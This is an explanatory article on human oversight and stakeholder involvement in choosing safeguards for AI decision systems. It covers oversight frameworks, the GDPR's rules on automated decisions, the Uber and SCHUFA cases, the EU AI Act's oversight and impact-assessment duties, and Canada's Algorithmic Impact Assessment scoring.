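# Human oversight and stakeholder involvement in choosing safeguards for AI systems

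## What it means to put people in the loop of a safeguard decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can step in to reduce its risks. Governments, standards bodies and companies rely on it most for systems that affect someone's money, health or liberty. Many of them also ask organisations to involve stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in the system, including the people it makes decisions about. Both practices are meant to help organisations choose and run safeguards. A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm from an AI system, including a decision not to deploy it. The risk that remains afterwards is called the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

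Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications, and after a year its analysts find that the model rejects applicants from one group far more often than other applicants with equally sound finances. The lender could retrain the model on better data, pay someone to read every rejection before it goes out, use the model only for small loans, or withdraw it and go back to loan officers.

People can be involved in choosing safeguards or in carrying them out. A risk committee, a product manager or conceivably a panel of borrowers makes a design-time choice, which is a decision about mitigations before the system goes into use or between periods of use. The employee who reads the rejections does runtime review, which means checking single outputs while the system is running, and she is herself one of the mitigations on the committee's list. She can reverse a rejection but can't retire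 the model. The committee can, though it will probably never see an applicant's file. The lender could therefore cite her work as evidence that people had a say in how it dealt with the bias, even though she had no part in that decision.

The lender's reviewer may also be poorly placed to catch a skewed rejection rate, because the skew shows up in the totals, while she reads one file at a time and each rejection may look defensible by itself. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. That reasoning holds for a single bad decision, but for a skewed rejection rate, the people who can see the totals and have the authority to change the model matter more.

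### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A human is *in the loop* when an output takes effect only after a person has acted on it, as when a lender sends a rejection letter only after a reviewer approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Humans are *in command* when they decide whether, when and how to use the system at all. "In the loop" and "on the loop" have long been used in debates about autonomous weapons, and the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) lists all three as ways to achieve oversight.

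Writers use terms such as "in the loop" and "in command" inconsistently. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment form for organisations by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, defines being in the loop as having the *capability* to intervene in every decision cycle. By that definition, a manager who can override scores but never has to look at them is in the loop. ALTAI's definition of being in command is more useful, because it covers a system's wider economic, social and legal effects and expressly includes the decision not to use the system in a particular situation.

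The power to refuse a whole system is easy to lose. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the arrangement to the level of risk: a human in the loop where risk is high or medium, a human on the loop where it is low, and humans in command as the ultimate authority over a system's objectives. But its example of command is a researcher who reviews an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial and approves, changes or rejects them. The researcher is only reviewing outputs, after somebody else has decided to use the system in the trial. Scaling oversight to risk is sensible, and a checklist from the EDPS (2026) also recommends it, with more formal and fail-safe processes for high-risk uses and lighter ones elsewhere. However, deciding how much oversight to have still leaves open whether the people involved can refuse an output or the whole system.

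### Layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026; twenty authors from fields ranging from law to computer science) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given someone the role and trained them for it, so a colleague who happens to spot an error doesn't qualify. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe, so having a full rota of reviewers isn't enough to show that it works.

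Gaube and colleagues' framework has a task layer, made up of the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them, and an oversight layer that surrounds it. They divide the oversight layer into at least three parts and illustrate them with a hospital. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer watches for drift (gradual change in a model's performance) across many cases and eventually retrains the model. In compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties, an officer orders retraining based on reports from patients.

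This scheme includes both runtime review and design-time choice. When the scan-reading tool starts to produce false findings, the radiologist overrides the output in front of her, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. The committee depends on the radiologist to tell it what she is seeing, and when such a link fails, the failure is easy to miss. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system, writing down who did what exposed a risk that neither of two official overseers would take responsibility.

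All these layers involve monitoring a task that is already running, but command in the full sense begins earlier, with the decision to buy the tool.

### Gates and switches

A reviewer can be part of a process without overseeing it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why by asking what would happen if the person were absent. Her involvement is *constitutive*, like a gate, if no output could take effect without her. It is *corrective*, like a switch, if the output would take effect anyway but she could stop or change it. For example, a lender's reviewer is a gate if letters wait for her approval, and a switch if they go out at midnight unless she pulls one. On a standard scale of automation, the two arrangements are neighbouring steps, which hides that the person's causal role differs in kind.

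If the reviewer with the gate approves several hundred letters a day without reading them, she is still in the loop, because no letter moves forward until she clicks. But Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared and who can consciously monitor the process and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. Clicking without reading doesn't meet that definition, and it makes her a component of the process. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

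One person can hold both roles. A driver sets the destination, which the car needs in order to operate, and also watches the automated driving in case it fails. Such a person is judging a process she is part of. Where nobody else is available, Baum and Laux suggest an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer, or a design that shows the reviewer when her judgement differs from an outside benchmark.

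Someone with a switch may use it *synchronously*, while the output can still be stopped, or *asynchronously*, as in a weekly audit that comes too late for last week's applicants but changes the model for next week's. Baum and Laux add an *anticipatory* form of oversight, in which people set limits on the system beforehand and revise them based on what it does. Of the three, this is the closest to choosing safeguards at design time. The limits must stay open to revision during the system's life, because otherwise they are just part of the design.

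An overseer who watches carefully and approves every output is still overseeing if she would have stopped a bad one. Ceremonial oversight is therefore best understood as human involvement that satisfies a formal requirement but *could not* have changed the outcome, which is a stronger criticism than saying it did not. A low rate of overrides (human decisions that depart from the system's recommendation) proves little on its own, because the model may be good or the reviewer may be inattentive.

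### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that separate these possibilities. An overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four to a degree that suits the context.

*Causal power* means that the person overseeing a system can make a relevant difference to it or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores whatever the person does. The EDPS describes a pseudo-option that involved a whole committee. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The case of Poland's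 job centres is less clear. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they were overloaded and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

*Epistemic access* means that she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The lender's reviewer would at least need the rejection rates by group, which the files on her desk don't contain.

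*Self-control* means that she can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job too dull to hold a normal person's attention. *Fitting intentions* means that she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to everyone's interests. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices between 2016 and 2019. In the EDPS's reading, it failed this second condition because staff could in theory override the notices, but management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The lender should worry about this condition too, since the EDPS also reports field experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

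Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also means well. This helps in assigning blame, because an employee without the power or knowledge to prevent a harm was neither an effective safeguard nor the right person to hold responsible. The weakness in their definitions is the word "sufficient", which they deliberately leave vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different things. Two honest auditors could therefore apply the conditions to the same reviewer and disagree.

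The best-known threat to human oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient scrutiny. Psychologists describe it as using the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The concept appears in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Automation bias becomes more likely as the system improves, since it is rational to attend to other things when the machine is nearly always right. A long run without accidents can also lead to what researchers call learned carelessness. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS recounts, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. When a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automatic, and some scholars call this arrangement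 "quasi-automation".

A partial remedy is to make reviewers think about a case for themselves before they decide. This seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, but it also makes people like the system less. Sterz and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed, and critics such as Ben Green doubt that people can do the job at all.

### Where the idea of ceremony comes from

Long before AI, sociologists noticed that organisations keep up procedures that have little to do with their work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that schools, hospitals and companies adopt offices, programmes and procedures partly because society regards them as proper. These bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. Since the official rules often fit the daily work badly, close inspection would only expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore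 *decouple* the two, keeping the formal structure for outsiders to see while staff do the work as practical needs dictate.

Some of their symptoms carry over easily to AI oversight. Goals become vague, and organizations focus on the activity instead of its result, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Performance data are no longer visible, and inspection becomes a ritual. A lender fits this description if it can report how many rejections its reviewer checked, but not how many she reversed or whether she was right to reverse them.

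A review can be ceremonial without anyone lying about it. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations run on good faith, with everyone assuming that everyone else is doing the job properly. They denied that this confidence was fraudulent, and it may even help people do their best in an awkward set-up. But it makes sincere participants poor witnesses to whether a review is ceremonial, because the reviewer and her manager may both believe in it.

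Meyer and Rowan were writing about organisations in general. The matching idea for stakeholders comes from Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in the US government's Model Cities programme, which funded the renewal of poor neighbourhoods, and she arranged what she had seen by how much power citizens had over the result:

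| Rungs, from the top | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|
| Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Citizen power |
| Placation, consultation, informing | Tokenism |
| Therapy, manipulation | Non-participation |

On the tokenism rungs of Arnstein's ladder, people can be informed and heard, but they cannot make sure that anyone acts on what they say. On the highest of these rungs, placation, citizens may advise but the powerholders keep the right to decide. A panel of borrowers that advises the lender's committee would be on this rung, and so would Ofqual's advisory group. Arnstein's example of bad consultation is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut. Officials presented a funding proposal that residents had not helped draft, then asked for a show of hands on each item, which an observer compared to asking who was in favour of motherhood.

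Delib, a public participation firm with an interest in the matter, objects that informing people is often essential to good participation, and that consultation can be a powerful, legally recognised way to hold governments to account. Arnstein's own account of Denver gives the objection some support, because consultation, a rung she counts as tokenism, changed a programme there. Planners wanted to offer consumer education to residents whose local shops overcharged them. The residents replied that those shops gave credit and cashed their pay cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead.

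The Denver residents had no guarantee that the planners would listen, and they could have done nothing if the planners had ignored them. So the ladder is a good guide to how much power people hold, but a less reliable guide to what happens in a particular case. Arnstein knew that the ladder was a simplification, and wrote that the real world might have 150 rungs. She also wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, so a company that consults one borrower can't assume that other borrowers agree.

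### Five questions for any case

1. **Who takes part?** They may be employees, outside experts or affected people, the stakeholders about whom the system makes or informs decisions. It also matters who picked them and to whom they answer. Arnstein describes boards with a few hand-picked poor members, whom the majority could easily outvote.

2. **At what point?** People who arrive before the lender buys its model can argue against having one. People who arrive after the launch get to discuss the wording of the rejection letter.

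3. **With what information?** A participant needs to know the likely harms and also the full list of options. Residents in Arnstein's surveys kept asking for playgrounds, partly because nobody had told them that prepaid health insurance might be available.

4. **With what power to refuse?** This could be power over a single output, over a proposed safeguard or over the system itself. Formal authority is only the start, as the Polish advisers found, and it helps to ask what happens to someone who uses it.

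5. **With what traceable effect on the outcome?** The best evidence is a record of what the organisation intended before people took part and what it did afterwards, with the reasons for any difference. If nothing changed, it takes more work to tell a sound plan from an empty procedure. The lender could slip some plainly wrong rejections into the reviewer's pile and count how many she sends back.

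## How European law separates real involvement from symbolic review

Two European Union laws address symbolic review. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, a court can examine after a decision whether a person really took part in it. The AI Act of 2024 requires organisations to choose safeguards and appoint overseers before they use a risky system. The case law so far comes from the GDPR because the relevant duties in the AI Act start only in December 2027.

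### A token gesture doesn't count

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

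Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender that has an employee review the model's output before sending a rejection letter can therefore argue that the article doesn't apply and that it owes the applicant none of these protections. Under that reading, the lender benefits from hiring a reviewer regardless of how well the reviewer does the job.

The EU's data protection regulators rejected this reading in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. A company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and it doesn't count as involvement if an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles without any actual influence on the result. Human involvement has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also expect the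 organisation to record what part people play, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires this assessment before high-risk uses of personal data.

These criteria overlap with causal power and epistemic access, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The guidelines are less useful for assessing a reviewer who has the authority and the data but too many files to review carefully in the time available.

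### What Uber could not show

The leading case on symbolic review began when Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary, Uber told the drivers that they had broken their contracts by committing fraud. The drivers lost a significant part of their income and had no personal contact with anyone from Uber.

Uber answered that people had made these decisions. It said that its software only flagged possible fraud, that specialists on a risk team in Kraków then investigated under internal protocols, and that two of them had to agree before the company deactivated a driver. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021. In a parallel case against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, the same court found a fully automated decision and ordered Ola to explain the logic behind it. According to Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021),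 this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

On paper, then, Uber had two reviewers who could stop a decision. But on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

The court objected that Uber had described a procedure but hadn't shown what its employees did in these drivers' cases. Uber gave no information about the employees' qualifications or knowledge, so the judges couldn't tell whether those employees were capable of questioning a fraud signal. No one had spoken to the drivers either, though that is an obvious way to check a suspicion. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a commentary by a Serbian law firm, presents the decision as a guide to what genuine involvement should include.

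The court held only that Uber had failed to show that its risk team played a real part, which is a narrower finding than the word "symbolic" suggests. The team may have read every file with care, and the court didn't establish that its members could never have changed an outcome. This rule is more useful to drivers than one requiring them to prove that the reviewers were inattentive. Uber holds the records of what its reviewers did, so drivers would nearly always lose under that requirement.

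Since the deactivations now counted as solely automated, the drivers had a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them. The court did not let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to an explanation, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an entry in a database run by the EU agency Eurofound. The entry also records a further ruling against Uber in October 2023. A companion judgment of 4 April, which WageIndicator also summarises, concerned drivers' access to data on ride matching, pricing and ratings. Classifying a decision as solely automated gives the person affected a basis for challenging it, though the exceptions in Article 22 still permit some such decisions.

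### When the score is the decision

Article 22 would still be easy to avoid if one company could compute a score and another could send the rejection letter. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It maintained that the banks made the decisions.

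In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in the case (C-634/21) that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 if only the bank's decision counted, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

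The SCHUFA ruling makes it legally relevant how often people depart from a score. A loan officer may have full authority to do so, but if she and her colleagues hardly ever use it, the score may count as the decision. A low override rate can therefore help bring the score within Article 22, even though it proves little about the quality of the review.

The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) takes a similar position, though it does not interpret the law. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS thinks the deployer should presume the process is automated and plan its oversight accordingly. One of its examples is VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this figure may reflect well-placed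 trust, but thinks it raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed new wording as part of a "Data Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU data law. Legislators were still negotiating the proposal when the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published *AI Omnibus*, its commentary on the separate package for AI.

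### Choosing safeguards under the AI Act

The AI Act applies at an earlier stage than Article 22, when safeguards are chosen, but its main duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These are either AI in products covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or AI for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, policing, public benefits and credit scoring. The lender's model falls under Annex III. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

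Article 9, which the European Commission publishes with the rest of the amended Act on its website, requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life. In choosing mitigations, the provider has to work through them in this order:

1. It eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. For risks that it can't eliminate, it adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate.
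3. It gives deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

A provider whose credit model rejects one group too often would therefore start by correcting the data and the model. It might then add an alert for diverging rejection rates, and it would warn lenders about any remaining disparity. Human review is not meant to come first, because Article 14 aims oversight in particular at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements.

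At the end of this process, the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes that judgement, so it initially falls to the provider. For credit scoring and most other Annex III uses, the provider also checks its own compliance before selling the system, though the authorities can challenge the result later. Deciding how many wrongly rejected borrowers are acceptable depends partly on values, and Article 9 gives borrowers no say in that decision. Providers must, however, consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and other vulnerable groups.

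Recital 65 comes closer to involving outsiders. It recommends that the provider document and explain its choice of measures and, "when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders". But a recital explains a law and helps courts interpret it; it can't create a duty by itself. Article 9 makes a documented risk management system compulsory, but no similar provision supports outside involvement, and the provider decides when it is relevant.

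Article 9 also applies only to risks that a provider can reasonably address through design, development or technical information. If the lender pays its reviewers by the number of files they close, the resulting risk arises after the sale, and the rest of the Act has to cover it.

### Giving the overseer a switch, and someone to use it

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and stop it safely.

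These powers mostly cover single outputs and a running system, not whether the lender keeps the model. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 generally provides for a switch, and a deployer can choose to add a gate.

The exception is remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A large exemption covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

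Two reviewers help most if they judge independently. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel check, in which neither knows what the other has concluded. The parallel check limits the influence of the first judgement and seems to fit Article 14's phrase "separately verified" better, although the Article doesn't expressly forbid the second reviewer from looking at the first one's answer. A two-person rule may not be enough on its own, since the Court of Appeal gave Uber's rule little weight without evidence of what either person had done.

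The provider can build controls into the system, but only the deployer can assign a suitable person to use them. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Competence and authority are already part of the regulators' test for Article 22 of the GDPR, and Article 26 adds training and support. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, so the article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per file.

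Article 26 also gives deployers something close to command over the system. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty simply by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

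Under Article 26, deployers' duties to the people affected are duties to inform them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. Informing people counts as tokenism on Arnstein's ladder.

### Who has to ask affected people

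The most natural place to consult affected people is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete before using an Annex III system. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The lender would have to describe how and how often it will use the model, which groups the model is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It would then have to notify the authorities of the results. Unlike Canada's scored assessment, Article 27 doesn't tie each level of impact to a specific set of safeguards.

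The lender must name the affected groups, but Article 27 doesn't oblige it to talk to them. That idea appears only in Recital 96, where deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Their involvement extends to designing the measures to be taken if a risk materialises, so they could help choose safeguards as well as describe harms. But "could" is even weaker than the "should" in Recital 65.

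The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the article, printed in the annex to a legal opinion by the consultancy AWO (2023), was much more demanding. It would have required all deployers except smaller ones to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. A deployer that couldn't find a plan to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. The final article contains neither the consultation requirements nor an express duty to refrain from use.

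The GDPR is stricter about consulting people than the newer AI Act, which only suggests it in recital 96. Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires organisations carrying out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate". That phrase leaves plenty of room for excuses, but it still qualifies a duty to consult. The EU's data protection regulators add in their guidelines that an organisation should record its reasons if it decides not to consult people or goes against their views. That record would show whether consultation had any traceable effect.

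| Provision | Who must act | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Organisations that automate significant decisions | Limits on solely automated decisions; a human on request in some cases | Duty, already applies |
| GDPR Article 35(9) | Organisations that assess data protection risks | Seeking the views of affected people | Duty "where appropriate", already applies |
| AI Act Article 9 | Provider | Order of mitigations; acceptable residual risk | Duty, postponed |
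| AI Act recital 65 | Provider | Explaining the choice; involving experts and stakeholders | Encouragement |
| AI Act Article 14 | Provider | Design for oversight; two-person checks on biometric matches | Duty, postponed |
| AI Act Article 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers; suspension; informing people | Duty, postponed |
| AI Act Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assessing the impact on fundamental rights | Duty, postponed |
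| AI Act recital 96 | The same deployers | Involving affected groups | Encouragement |

Consumer and human rights bodies have tried to strengthen the weak entries through interpretation. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, argues that an impact assessment is meaningful only if affected groups and experts deliberate on it and the deployer documents the discussion well enough for others to review. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) called for public consultation on the questionnaire that deployers will fill in. The AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, has to write that questionnaire, and Mantelero (2024) proposed the main elements of a model version in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*.

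Deployers may need help from the people their systems affect. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in high-risk fields and found that many organisations didn't know how to systematically assess or mitigate risks to fundamental rights. Such an organisation can miss a harm that the people affected by its decisions would have quickly pointed out.

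### The 2026 delay

Most of these AI Act duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. They said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance unduly expensive.

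The amendment keeps the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 26 but changes some related rules. The general duty to ensure that staff have enough AI literacy is now a duty to take measures that support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. The more specific training requirement for overseers in Article 26 remains. AI in machinery moves to separate product legislation, and the Commission must add the relevant requirements to that legislation. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit duties such as those in Articles 9 and 14 where existing law protects people at least as well.

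Under the amended Article 27, a deployer may insert parts of its data protection impact assessment into the fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them, where those parts already meet an obligation. ECNL had recommended cross-references and welcomed the decision to keep the rights assessment, which some companies had wanted to abolish. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of digital rights groups that ECNL also signed, accepts that this can avoid duplication but warns that deployers might refer to the older document and skip the new work. The worry is reasonable because data protection assessments tend to concentrate on data security, and AWO concluded in 2023 that they couldn't replace a full review of fundamental rights. Cross-references could also be useful if they carry over a record of what affected people said under Article 35(9).

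The transitional rules may matter more than any of these edits. If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk duties don't apply to it unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A single unit is enough to qualify for the exemption, and the provider may then keep selling the same type and model. EDRi points out that this gives providers a reason to launch early. As written, the rules would let the lender buy such a system in 2028 and have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the lender because it has no such exemption.

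In the meantime, the details depend on documents that were late when lawmakers agreed to the delay. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including those on risk management and oversight, and the amendment adds Article 26. The amendment sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product law, but no deadline for these. European standards bodies are also working on a standard that covers human oversight. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standard could settle in practice what "effectively overseen" means.

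### Awareness without a test

Article 14 also requires providers to supply a system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier objected in 2025 that this regulates awareness of the bias but not the bias itself. A provider could put a warning on the login screen and claim to have complied, and the article has no measure of whether the reviewer then catches more errors.

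Laux and Ruschemeier also think that the duty falls too heavily on providers. Providers have to enable awareness of the bias, but much of it comes from working conditions, which deployers control. The lender's provider can explain that the model makes mistakes, but it can't lengthen the ninety seconds that the lender allows for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and both providers and deployers to answer for the result.

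Testing for the bias would be hard, though. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments with real overseers, which cost more and depend heavily on context. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works, but testing whether a tired employee would press it requires cases in which the right answer is known. In lending, the bank may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

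Airports partly solve this problem with threat image projection, a technique the EDPS recommends as a model. Software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images that security staff are screening. The staff find out at once whether they spotted them, and the employer gets a detection rate. A lender could do much the same with invented applications that deserve approval. This works better for blatant errors than for a skewed rejection rate, because each planted file has to look wrong by itself.

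The EDPS also wants outside auditors to examine how far reviewers depend on the system and whether they have enough time. Where speed isn't critical, it suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Training should include examples of the system failing, because research indicates that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. Affected people should have ways to report errors, and the organisation should tell them what it changed as a result. The EDPS adds that some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, shouldn't be used at all, however good the reviewer is. It ends by calling for standard metrics of oversight, because it expects human involvement to become a formality without them.

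Defenders of the Act can reply that its critics read one phrase in isolation. Awareness of automation bias is one item on a list that also includes the power to override, and Article 26 adds competence, authority and support. Human oversight supplements safer design and isn't meant to compensate for a bad model. A radiologist and a border guard also face different errors and work at different speeds, so a single numerical test would fit poorly, which is a good reason to leave the figures to standards.

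Article 9 is the strongest point in the Act's favour. It requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, to ensure that it meets the Act's other technical requirements, including Article 14. So the law arguably requires a test of whether people can oversee the system. But the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, and it runs the test before a particular lender has set its staffing levels and bonuses. A test of the lender's own reviewers would have to come under Article 26, and the Commission could ask for one in its guidelines on that article.

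## Canada's scored impact assessment

Canada's federal government uses a points system to decide how much human oversight an automated system needs. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and binds federal departments that use software in administrative decisions. These are official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to approve an immigration application or a benefit claim. Before using such a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), an online questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, each with its own minimum safeguards.

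The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems where an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. (The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire.) The directive doesn't cover systems that departments built or bought before April 2020, or systems still in testing.

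### From answers to a level

The AIA has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026, gives the maximum points for each part:

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
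| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The tool turns these points into a level as follows:

1. It adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score, and the mitigation points to get the mitigation score.
2. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw impact score stands. If it is 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score.
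3. It expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum impact score. Up to 25% is level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is level III (high), and anything above that is level IV (very high).

Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so a department needs 62 mitigation points for the deduction. With 61 it gets nothing.

Because the score is a sum, a system that could cause severe harm can still score low if its other answers are mild. The impact part covers how badly a decision could hurt someone's rights, health or finances and whether the harm is reversible. A system with the worst possible answers there and no other risk points would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is only level II. The data questions are worth slightly more points than the whole impact part. A system with no points on data and the maximum everywhere else would score 67% and stay below level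 IV.

Departments score themselves. The Secretariat recommends a team with varied expertise and warns departments that they may have to produce evidence for their answers. It also tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a department that doesn't know gets no credit, but on risk questions it makes the system look safer. Some questions, such as whether the training data are biased, limit this problem by offering "unsure" as an answer and asking for an explanation.

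### Points for consulting people

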